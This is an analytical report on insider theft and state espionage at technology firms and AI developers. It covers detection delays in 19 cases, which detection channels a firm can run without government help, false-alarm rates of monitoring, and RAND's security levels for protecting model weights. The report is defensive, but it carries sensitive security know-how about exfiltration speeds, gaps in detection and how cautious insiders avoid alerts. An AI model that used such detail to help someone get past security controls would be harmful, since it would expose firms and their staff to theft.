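Britain offers firms a clearer public source of security advice. The National Protective Security Authority, which opened in 2023 as part of MI5, publishes advice for companies that have no classified work. Its Secure Innovation guidance, written with the National Cyber Security Centre, is for young technology firms and covers investors, partners and staff. The government has also helped pay for security reviews at small firms. In 2023 MI5's director said that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online.

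British law also covers this kind of insider better now, because the National Security Act 2023 made it a crime to obtain or disclose a trade secret for a foreign power, punishable by up to 14 years in prison. But the Act does not entitle a British firm to be told that one of its engineers is meeting a foreign intelligence officer. MI5 decides case by case whether to tell the firm, as the FBI does.

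The Dutch government runs a business desk for economic security, where a company can ask about a worrying partner or investor, and a separate desk for universities. In 2025 the Netherlands widened its espionage law, which had mainly protected state secrets, to cover passing on other sensitive information for a foreign government. The AIVD also seems more willing to tell affected employers when an officer is expelled. The 2020 case is the best evidence for this, though it is a single case that the government chose to publicise. The service could speak because it was ending the operation anyway. While it was still watching the Russian officer, the firms whose employees he was paying may have known no more than Twitter did before it was warned.

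## How much had been taken by the time each channel worked?

Ali Alzabarah had allegedly been opening Twitter users' data for months when intelligence officials warned the company about him. In nearly all of the cases described so far, the first lead came after a theft, but the delay ranged from two days to many years.

The table lists 19 cases, grouped roughly by channel. It leaves out cases in which neither date is public, such as ASML's. Material counts as having left the firm once it was outside the employer's control, even if nobody else is known to have received it.

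| Firm and insider | State link | First known theft | First lead | Who had it | Detection delay | Had material left? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, employee approached by Kriuchkov | Not shown | None | August 2020 | The employee | No theft | No |
| Apple, Jizhong Chen | Not shown | June 2018 (alleged) | January 2019 | A co-worker | 7 months | To his laptop (alleged) |
| Unnamed manufacturer, paid consultant | Not shown | Unknown | Unknown | A job applicant | Over 5 years | To a competitor |
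| Google, Linwei Ding | Not shown | 21 May 2022 | 2–8 December 2023 | Google | 18 months | To private accounts |
| Google, two sisters | Not shown | Unknown | 2023 | Google | Unknown | Abroad (alleged) |
| OpenAI, Abdulrahman Alfozan | Not shown | September 2026 (alleged) | 30 September 2026 | OpenAI | Up to 4 weeks | To his computer (alleged) |
| TSMC, former employees | Not shown | Unknown | By August 2025 | TSMC | Unknown | In photographs (alleged) |
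| Apple, Xiaolang Zhang | Not shown | Last days in the job | His resignation, 2018 | A supervisor | Days, as far as is known | To his wife's computer |
| Phillips 66, Hongjin Tan | Not shown | Unknown | 12 December 2018 | Phillips 66 | Unknown | On a drive he returned |
| Motorola, Hanjuan Jin | Not shown | 26 February 2007 | 28 February 2007 | US customs | 2 days | Yes, but not the country |
| IBM, Jiaqiang Xu | Not shown | By May 2014 | 2014 | An unnamed source | Unknown | To customers |
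| GE Aviation, David Zheng | Proven | Mid-2017 | By 1 November 2017 | Probably the FBI | Under 6 months | To China |
| GE Power, Xiaoqing Zheng | Not shown | 2014, if the thumb-drive copying counts | November 2017 | The FBI | 3 to 4 years | On a thumb drive |
| Twitter, Ali Alzabarah | Alleged | 2015 | Late 2015 | Intelligence officials | Months | To private notes (alleged) |
| Twitter, Ahmad Abouammo | Proven | About December 2014 | Late 2015 to August 2016 | The FBI | 12 to 20 months | To a Saudi adviser |
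| Verizon, Ping Li | Proven | 2015 | Not public | Unknown | At most 9 years | To China |
| Power Paragon, Chi Mak | Proven | Unknown | 2004 | The FBI | Unknown | Agents stopped one disk in 2005 |
| Boeing, Dongfan Chung | Proven | Unknown; he offered help in 1979 | 2005–2006 | The FBI | At most 27 years | To China |
| MBB, Manfred Rotsch | Proven | Unknown | 1981–1982 | French intelligence | Many years | To the KGB |

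Only the Tesla employee's report came before any loss. Government intelligence stopped many Cold War volunteers at their first attempt, but it stopped no one that early in these company cases. Customs officers caught Jin after she had taken Motorola's papers out of the building but before she could take them out of the country.

No channel was reliably fast after a theft. Reports and tips from people took from seven months to more than five years, company checks from a few days to 18 months, and government leads from less than six months to many years. These ranges overlap too much to rank the channels, and the only travel case was a random check.

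Apple and Phillips 66 each investigated an engineer only after he had resigned. The IBM developer had also left by the time undercover agents contacted him, and Abouammo had left Twitter months before anyone is known to have suspected him.

### From Ding's first upload to Google's discovery

The records for Linwei Ding are complete enough to break the delay in detecting him into parts. The dates come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), except for those of the August upload and the closing of the case, which The Wire China reported from his trial.

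| Period | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 | 346 | Ding uploaded files, and Google's logs recorded it |
| 2 May to 2 December 2023 | 214 | One known upload, a product video in August |
| 2 to 8 December 2023 | 6 | Google detected a new batch and questioned him |
| 8 to 29 December 2023 | 21 | Google closed the case, and Ding resigned |

Google got its first lead 560 to 566 days (about 18 months) after the first upload and discovered the earlier uploads after 587 days.

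The alert had little to do with the chip designs Ding had taken. According to The Wire China, Google noticed 66 files, some containing information about its employees, and worried that he might be leaving and planning to hire colleagues. The investigator asked him about this, had him sign a statement and closed the case. Google searched the older logs and found the main theft only after someone tipped it off on 29 December about Ding's business in Beijing.

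Most of those 587 days added little to the loss. Ding uploaded 129 files on the first day and nearly 600 documents by the end of July 2022, out of a little over 1,200 that prosecutors counted in all. The documents from those first ten weeks included 55 of the 105 trade secrets that prosecutors eventually alleged, so an alert after three months could have prevented only about half of the loss. As far as is known, the last 241 days added the video and the 66 files.

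In the 21 days after the interview, Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer, as the U.S. Attorney's Office reported, and booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. The FBI searched his home on 6 January. Google had a way to notice the problem sooner. According to the indictment, its systems alerted security staff when an employee's door badge and network address showed different locations. It isn't public whether an alert went off when a colleague scanned Ding's badge for him that month.

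It is also not known whether the stolen documents reached anyone. The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded them. But he shared the August video with the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus, and prosecutors said it showed technology Google had built. Ding's lawyers said at sentencing that his company was defunct, according to Mint. Google had lost control of its secrets, but a competitor may have gained little from them.

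It also took time to count what Ding had taken. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) reported only about half as many files in his first account as the February 2025 indictment did, although the FBI had searched the account in January 2024. Prosecutors may have counted only the files they had reviewed by then. A company's first estimate after discovering a theft will probably be low.

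### Are thieves caught when they leave?

Collins and colleagues report that most employees who steal intellectual property do so within 30 days before or after leaving. They give no percentage, and the finding covers intellectual property thieves in general. They write only that most of the insiders in the 29 thefts for foreign beneficiaries stole shortly before resigning or taking another job. They recommend keeping access logs for at least a month and reviewing them whenever an employee resigns.

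The finding is a good reason to review departing employees. Xiaolang Zhang's network activity rose sharply in his last days at Apple, and Jin took Motorola's files in the two days before her flight. The workload is also small. If a firm of 5,000 loses a tenth of its staff each year, security has to review 500 people, or about two per working day.

But a company that checks only departing employees will find mostly thefts by them. Some of the thefts in the CERT database probably came to light through such checks, so the share that happened near a departure may be too high. The true share could still be a majority.

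The 30-day figure can also reflect an insider's last theft but not his earlier ones. In one of the 29 cases, a product engineer at a car manufacturer downloaded design specifications nearly two years before he left and used them to look for work with competitors. The night before he left, he copied thousands more documents, worth over $20 million, to an external drive. He sent his resignation letter two weeks after travelling abroad to his new job, so a review prompted by the letter would have started after he was gone.

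At Google, a 30-day review would have covered the 66 files and, if the logs recorded it, the download to Ding's own computer. Even a 90-day review would have missed his main series of uploads.

Even so, Ding began stealing when he was preparing to leave. In May 2022, the month of his first upload, he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up. According to The Wire China, the start-up offered him a senior post in June, and he accepted, planning to start that autumn. He then stayed at Google for another year and a half. CERT's explanation may be right about his motives, but an employer usually learns that an employee is leaving only when the employee announces it.

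An insider working for a foreign state may never resign, because he is more useful to his handler in his job. None of the six insiders in the table with a proven state link was detected through a resignation. Abouammo left Twitter, but he had begun looking up the Saudi critic's details months earlier, so a review of his last 30 days there would probably have missed those lookups.

If an engineer steals files at an even rate for five years, a review of his last 90 days will cover about 5% of what he took. That might be enough to raise suspicion, but the company would have to search much older logs to find the rest.

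### How far to trust the dates

The recorded delays are probably too short. Some insiders will have stolen earlier than anyone can show, especially if the company deleted its old logs. Even in Ding's case, the start date depends on what counts as theft. He took notes from Google's internal site on his work laptop for years, and on 21 May 2022 he turned 129 of them into PDF files and uploaded them. Prosecutors dated the theft from the uploads, but he may have copied some of the material much earlier, already intending to take it.

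Recent cases also have short delays partly because there hasn't been time for long ones. A table drawn up in 2026 can't include an engineer who began in 2022 and won't be found until 2040, or anyone who is never found. This cutoff also makes the Cold War cases look slower by comparison, so they aren't good evidence that governments take longer than companies to find spies.

The comparison is even weaker for insiders with state links, because most of the delays known with any precision belong to people who stole for a new job or their own business. Eight of the 18 thefts have no known delay or only a rough limit, and these include four of the six with a proven state link. The best evidence on state-linked insiders is that several worked for years before anyone noticed.

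### Know-how and model weights

A long delay does the most damage when the insider keeps taking new material. Insiders usually take engineering know-how this way, because designs change, tests produce new results, and the recipient comes back with questions. Chung built up his collection of papers over a long career. Catching an insider like him after one year instead of ten could save most of what he would have taken. That estimate assumes a steady rate, which doesn't always hold, since Ding took half of his documents in ten weeks.

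An insider can take a model's weights in a single copy. Copying a one-terabyte model at 100 megabytes per second would take less than three hours. Every delay between theft and detection in the table was longer than that, including the two days at Motorola. Customs officers could still recover Motorola's papers because Jin had to carry them onto a plane. They might also recover a hard drive, but not an upload.

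None of the 19 cases is known to have involved model weights, so there is no record of how long that kind of theft takes to detect. A developer that detected it late would still know which model had been stolen and could stop the insider from copying the next one. But it could not get the first model back, since whoever had the weights could make more copies.

The speed at which data can leave a company therefore matters as much as the speed of detection. If no employee could move more than ten gigabytes a day out of the systems that hold the weights, copying the same terabyte would take 100 days. An alert after four weeks, as at OpenAI, would come when the employee had copied about 28% of the model, and an incomplete copy is probably of little use. The seven months that passed before a colleague reported Chen at Apple would be enough time for two complete copies.

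## Which channels could an AI developer run without government support?

An insider at an AI developer could copy a model's weights in an afternoon, possibly without any government having warned the company. A company searching for that person alone would have no classified warnings, search warrants, access to bank or border records, or sources inside foreign intelligence services. It could still call the police once it had evidence. OpenAI did so after finding the hidden recorder, Tucker reported, and the FBI made an arrest nine days after the discovery.

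Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the company can also sue the thief in US federal court. In extraordinary circumstances, the judge can have officers seize the stolen material before the thief hears of the case. But the company has to say who has the material and roughly where it is, so the courts, like the police, can help only once it has a lead.

### Grading the five channels

"Available" means here that a company can run the channel by itself, whether or not it often succeeds.

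| Channel | Grade | What the company keeps | What it loses | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports by employees | Available | The report, and a check of its own records | The means to identify or arrest the recruiter | Tesla, 2020 |
| Stings and double agents | Partly available | Canary files, test purchases from a suspicious seller | Warrants, immunity for a witness, arrest abroad | GE Aviation and Yanjun Xu |
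| Company monitoring | Available | Alerts, access logs, leaver reviews, room searches | Private accounts and devices | Google and Linwei Ding |
| Travel, money and outside jobs | Partly available | Declared posts, company registers, log-ins from abroad | Bank, tax and border records | Ding's appearance in Beijing; Motorola and Hanjuan Jin for the loss |
| Government intelligence | Unavailable | General published advice | Any lead that starts inside a foreign service | Twitter and Ali Alzabarah |

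In nine of the 19 cases compared for their delays, the first lead came from the company, its staff or a job applicant, so it would still have come without government help. Nobody has shown a link to a state in any of the nine. Prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, one of the nine, of intending to benefit the Chinese government, but the judge threw out his economic espionage convictions. Seven of the other ten cases have a proven or alleged state link. As far as is known, government agencies exposed six of these, and nobody has disclosed the first lead in the seventh, Ping Li's. On this record, a developer working alone would catch engineers who steal for a new job but miss those a state recruited.

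Known cases probably understate what a developer could detect without government support, because agencies that watch foreign services were always likely to find the insiders with state links, and Twitter's own logs could have pointed to Ali Alzabarah and Ahmad Abouammo. But Boeing is not known to have had any record that would have revealed the papers in Dongfan Chung's house.

Some channels are only partly available to a developer and take some effort to use. Collins and colleagues recommend that engineers tell their employer about any trip abroad, carry a loaned laptop holding only the documents they need, and return it for wiping. This limits what a traveller can hand over from the laptop, but it doesn't show whom he met. The company can see almost nothing of its employees' finances.

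Employee reports work badly when the person under suspicion is in charge. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that by the time security staff raise concerns, an executive may be too emotionally invested to listen (Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*). Staff who worry about the chief executive need a way to reach the board.

### The false-alarm arithmetic

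Monitoring is the easiest channel for a developer to expand, because the developer can buy software and hire analysts. But when very few employees are recruited insiders, even an accurate system will mostly flag innocent people.

A developer might have 5,000 staff, two of them recruited insiders, and software that flags 90% of insiders and wrongly flags 1% of honest staff. On average, the software would flag 1.8 insiders (90% of 2) and about 50 honest people (1% of 4,998). Only about 3.5% of the roughly 52 people flagged would be insiders.

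Suppose the security office then looks for a second sign, such as an undeclared post at a foreign company, that 80% of insiders and 4% of honest employees show, making it 20 times more likely in an insider. The 52 people include, on average, 1.8 insiders and 50 honest employees. About 1.4 of the insiders and two of the honest employees would show the second sign, so about 42% of those who remain would be insiders.

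This works only if honest people who set off the first alarm are no more likely than other honest people to show the second sign. Often they are more likely to. An engineer who has just changed projects, for example, downloads a lot of unfamiliar files and may also log in at odd hours to catch up. If 40% of the wrongly flagged staff show the second sign, rather than 4%, then 20 honest people remain alongside the 1.4 insiders, and insiders make up less than 7% of those still flagged.

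| Group | Insiders | Honest staff | Share who are insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 2 | 4,998 | 0.04% |
| Flagged by the software | 1.8 | 50 | 3.5% |
| Flagged, with an independent second sign | 1.4 | 2 | 42% |
| Flagged, with a second sign that has the same innocent cause | 1.4 | 20 | 6.7% |

Signs that come from family ties are especially likely to mislead in this way. Someone whose parents live abroad visits and phones them, sends them money and perhaps owns part of a flat there. An investigator may count these as four separate suspicious facts, although they all have the same innocent explanation.

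An insider who hides one warning sign may also hide others. Someone who keeps his downloads small to avoid an alert has probably been careful to hide his outside job too, so a company that requires two signs before it acts may miss him even if it finds one.

The inputs above are favorable to the software. No company has published a tested detection rate for recruited insiders, and Google's first known alert about Ding came about 18 months after his uploads began. The number of insiders is a guess. If there are 20, about 27% of the people flagged are insiders, but if there are none, everyone flagged is innocent.

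If the software wrongly flags a random 1% of honest staff each month, it will flag about 11% of them, or nearly 570 people, at least once in a year.

Alerts can still be useful, depending on how the company responds. If a flagged person has a 3.5% chance of being guilty, the sensible response is a quiet search of their logs, which takes a few hours and harms nobody if it finds nothing. At 42%, the person is still probably innocent, so the company would be justified in monitoring them more closely, as GE did with Xiaoqing Zheng, but not in dismissing them.

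### When one copy is the whole loss

An alert the morning after someone steals model weights comes too late, even if it is correct, so a developer has to rely more on measures that work before anyone is under suspicion. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American think tank RAND, sets out many of these measures and draws on interviews with 32 experts, including eight senior security staff from leading AI companies.

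Cutting the number of people who can reach the weights is the most direct measure. If 1,000 of the 5,000 staff have access and the two insiders are a random pair, there is a 36% chance that at least one of them can reach the weights. If only 50 have access, the chance is 2%. Recruiters don't choose at random, but one who targets people with access would have to win over one of those 50, whom the company can train and watch closely.

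Alerts are also more reliable in a small group. If one of the 50 is an insider, the same software has a 90% chance of flagging him and raises about 0.5 false alarms on average. About 65% of its alerts are then correct, compared with 3.5% across the whole company.

Companies often give employees more access than their work requires. In at least 14 of the 29 thefts that Collins and colleagues studied, the insider could see information that the firm should have restricted to people who needed it.

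Experts disagree on how far to cut the number of people with access to a model's weights. According to RAND, some insisted that the weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. RAND suggests that better software can ease the conflict, because most people who work with a model don't need to read all the weights. They can use the model through an interface that answers their requests without letting them copy the weights.

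Two-person approval requires a colleague's consent before anyone can copy the model weights or change who may copy them. It stops a lone insider only if the colleague checks the request. An insider who can pick the approver will pick a friend or someone busy, so the company can assign approvers at random. It can also test approvers by mixing in requests they should refuse. If they approve most of those, the rule does little more than delay an insider.

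RAND's experts also argued heatedly about limiting outgoing data so that copying a model would take months instead of hours. Some thought such limits would be extremely useful and barely hinder legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and harmful. One difficulty is that the limits must leave room for the answers the same data centres send to customers all day.

Research ideas are much harder to secure. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems, which are spread through code, documents, messages and people's heads. Some can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A transfer limit that delays the theft of a terabyte for months would not slow the theft of one sentence. Developers therefore depend more on staff reporting recruitment approaches and on finding a thief early enough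 to protect next year's work.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels for protecting model weights, SL1 to SL5, based on the attackers each should probably stop. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds against insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, basic training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | A record of every copy of the weights |
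| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | An insider-threat programme, approval by several people, copy-resistant interfaces, searches for hidden devices |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, including states | A more advanced insider programme, occasional integrity tests of staff, limits on output enforced by hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone, complete isolation of stored weights |

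RAND deliberately left insiders out of SL2, although it describes them as one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 is the first level that deals with them, and its examples include disgruntled employees. A state-recruited insider has an employee's access and an intelligence service's money, patience and advice, so stopping one is more naturally a task for SL4 or SL5. A developer that truthfully says it has reached SL3 is therefore not claiming that it can stop a state-recruited insider.

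RAND judged in 2024 that SL5, its highest security level, was not yet possible, and that a developer would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

Two later proposals aim for Security Level 5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, released in March 2026 and revised that June, contains 43 controls and concentrates on buildings, hardware and workforce, which need years of planning. Its target is 2028 or 2029, though the details may change because this is a first revision. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who also led RAND's 2024 work, calls for a national programme with personnel security among its five main needs.

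RAND's security levels are based on structured expert opinion, not test results. Only two of the 32 interviewees were insider-threat specialists, and the experts agreed less about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

Outsiders can't check how secure a given developer is. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that no developer states this publicly and that some model weights were still stored on researchers' own machines. For companies that want to start immediately, RAND lists reducing the number of people with access to the weights, setting up an insider-threat programme and having outside specialists simulate attacks.

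### What developers claim

Developers now talk more openly about insiders. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a Financial Times report on their offices and hiring. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and divides its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own employees, and says it vets staff strictly and monitors for insider risk. Meta closes its superintelligence team's building to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

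Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing is franker than most company statements because American securities law penalises firms that hide known risks. The company disclosed that people seeking jobs under false identities had already targeted it. It also warned that outsiders could pressure employees to share sensitive data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. That warning describes a possibility and isn't evidence that anyone at Anthropic has given in.

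Developers' safety policies, which set out the protections they will apply to dangerous models, may promise little protection against state-recruited insiders. Anthropic's 2025 policy, since revised, is an unusually clear example. In May of that year, the company put a stricter security standard into force for its strongest model, with two-person authorisation for access to the weights and early limits on outgoing data. But the standard did not promise protection against employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights, or against employees compromised by a state.

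OpenAI's spokesperson said the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states, according to *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. She did not say whether this would stop an employee who works for a nation-state. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security measures using RAND's levels, which makes its aims easier to compare, but recommending a level does not prove the company has reached it.

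In the same Reuters report, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that most of its code sat in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could read the details of projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. One person said that in August 2026 the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work.

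Outsiders may also have been able to reach the shared store, which insiders can do without breaking into anything. The security firm Hacktron AI said that three of its researchers got into it in July, after breaking into employees' ChatGPT accounts with the help of an Anthropic model. OpenAI thanked them and took steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

### The dispute over vetting and monitoring

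Advocates of heavier vetting point to how valuable what AI companies hold is and how fast they hire. Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, a Wall Street Journal report, quotes Randy Watt, whose firm sells security assessments, as saying that one caught employee means "half a dozen out there". He gave no evidence for the number. Several Trump administration officials go further and see employing Chinese nationals at AI companies as a national security weakness.

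Aviv Nahum, who runs a start-up that sells software to detect insider risks, argues that a company can't rely on checking a person once, because threats can develop later. He has a commercial interest in this view, but the cases support it. Abouammo joined Twitter the year before he met the Saudi adviser who paid him, so a background check at hiring would have found nothing. This supports monitoring what people do with sensitive files, but not screening them by nationality.

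Critics of nationality screening argue that developers would lose talent. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. Researchers who can't work for an American developer may work for a Chinese one. Screening out foreigners would also have missed some of the best-documented spies, including Chung, Chi Mak, Ping Li and Abouammo, who were all American citizens. The Tesla employee who reported Egor Kriuchkov was a Russian immigrant.

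Singling out one group gives a weak result even under assumptions that favor it. If both insiders in the company of 5,000 belonged to a group of 1,000 staff with ties to one country, and the company ran its software only on that group, it would flag about 12 people. On average, 1.8 of them, or 15%, would be insiders. That is better than the 3.5% from running the software on all staff, but adding an independent second sign that applies to everyone could raise the share to 42%. This would also avoid breaking the law against discrimination by national origin, and it could catch insiders recruited from outside the group.

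Monitoring can also discourage dissent, because employees know that a team reading messages to find spies can also find out who talked to a journalist or a regulator. At OpenAI, the complaints about lax security came from employees, so a company that frightens its staff into silence may lose its best source of warnings about its security.

In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo that called the company China's leading AI lab, and he later shared it with some board members. He said in a 2024 interview that OpenAI gave him a formal warning for this, and that a personnel officer told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage. OpenAI dismissed him that year over an alleged leak and denied that his security concerns were the reason. People who want tighter security can cite him as someone whose warning the company brushed aside for fear of appearing biased,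 while people who want to protect dissent can cite him as an employee who got into trouble for speaking up.

A company can avoid part of the dispute by monitoring its systems rather than its employees' opinions. A log of who opened the weights doesn't record what employees think of management, so monitoring it closely does little harm to free speech. Reading everyone's chat messages does much more harm, and the prosecuted cases don't show that it finds more recruited insiders. The company can also apply stricter vetting to the few dozen people who could copy the weights, regardless of nationality, without applying it to the thousands of other employees.

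The remaining disagreement is about speed. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, access will stay broad regardless of what anyone concludes about vetting.

### Private substitutes

Developers are turning to former intelligence staff faster than to any other substitute for government support. Ma cites Revelio Labs workforce data, compiled by Reuters, showing that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence roles in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine, and Nvidia hired 16. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. The figures don't separate people who look for insiders from people who study outside hackers.

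Former intelligence officers hired by a developer know how a foreign service picks a target and builds a relationship, and can teach engineers to notice the signs. They can interview a frightened employee without making him hostile, and may also know whom to call at the FBI. But they have no warrants, may not use the secrets they learned on the job, and no longer have access to the government's sources or to newly intercepted messages.

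The hiring may slightly weaken the government channel. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, told Reuters that demand for experienced people exceeds supply. At least some of them would otherwise be available to the FBI, whose counterintelligence squads are reportedly understaffed.

Commercial intelligence firms such as Strider search public records for links between employees and foreign states. They can find a company registration or a research affiliation in a language that the security office doesn't read. The case against Anming Hu began with machine-translated material of this kind and ended in an acquittal. A paid report of a foreign tie should therefore count as at most one sign of recruitment.

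Firms that share information could spot patterns that one employer can't see. Collins and colleagues describe two engineers who took secrets from four employers between them and founded a company with money from a foreign government. Each employer could see only part of the theft. The leading developers already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses.

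Sharing the names of suspected employees is much harder than sharing technical warnings. A firm that passes on a false suspicion may face a defamation claim, and a shared list of people not to hire could break competition and privacy law. Companies that sue each other over poached staff also have limited trust in one another. Developers could more safely pool details of the recruiters, including the names they use, their account addresses, their invented consultancies and the accounts that pay their fees. A single office could compare these details and tell each member which of its staff to question, without passing anyone's name to a competitor.

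Fake recruitment approaches to staff are a poor way to find an insider, though RAND includes occasional integrity tests at SL4. These tests can measure how often employees report approaches, which companies otherwise have to guess. If security staff send believable approaches to 200 employees and 60 report them, the reporting rate is about 30%, give or take six percentage points.

That figure helps a company estimate how well reports protect it, because a recruiter usually has to try several people. If he approaches ten engineers and each has a 30% chance of reporting him, the chance that at least one does is 97%. If each has a 5% chance, it is only 40%. The estimate is optimistic, since a good recruiter chooses people who seem unlikely to talk, and it doesn't apply to insiders who volunteer to spy. But it suggests that a company needs only a fair share of its employees to report, along with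 a security office that then asks whom else the recruiter has contacted.

OpenAI uses a milder method. According to Mint, its training sessions include the story of a stranger with a child who befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and asks about work. Staff also hear warnings about offers of money or romance. These stories damage trust less than deceiving staff would, but they don't show how many employees would report such a stranger.

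A developer that stages fake recruitment approaches to test its staff can limit the harm by announcing that it runs such tests, publishing only totals and punishing nobody who fails to report. It should also tell staff to report every approach, even one that looks like a test, so that an engineer who mistakes a real recruiter for a tester still reports him.
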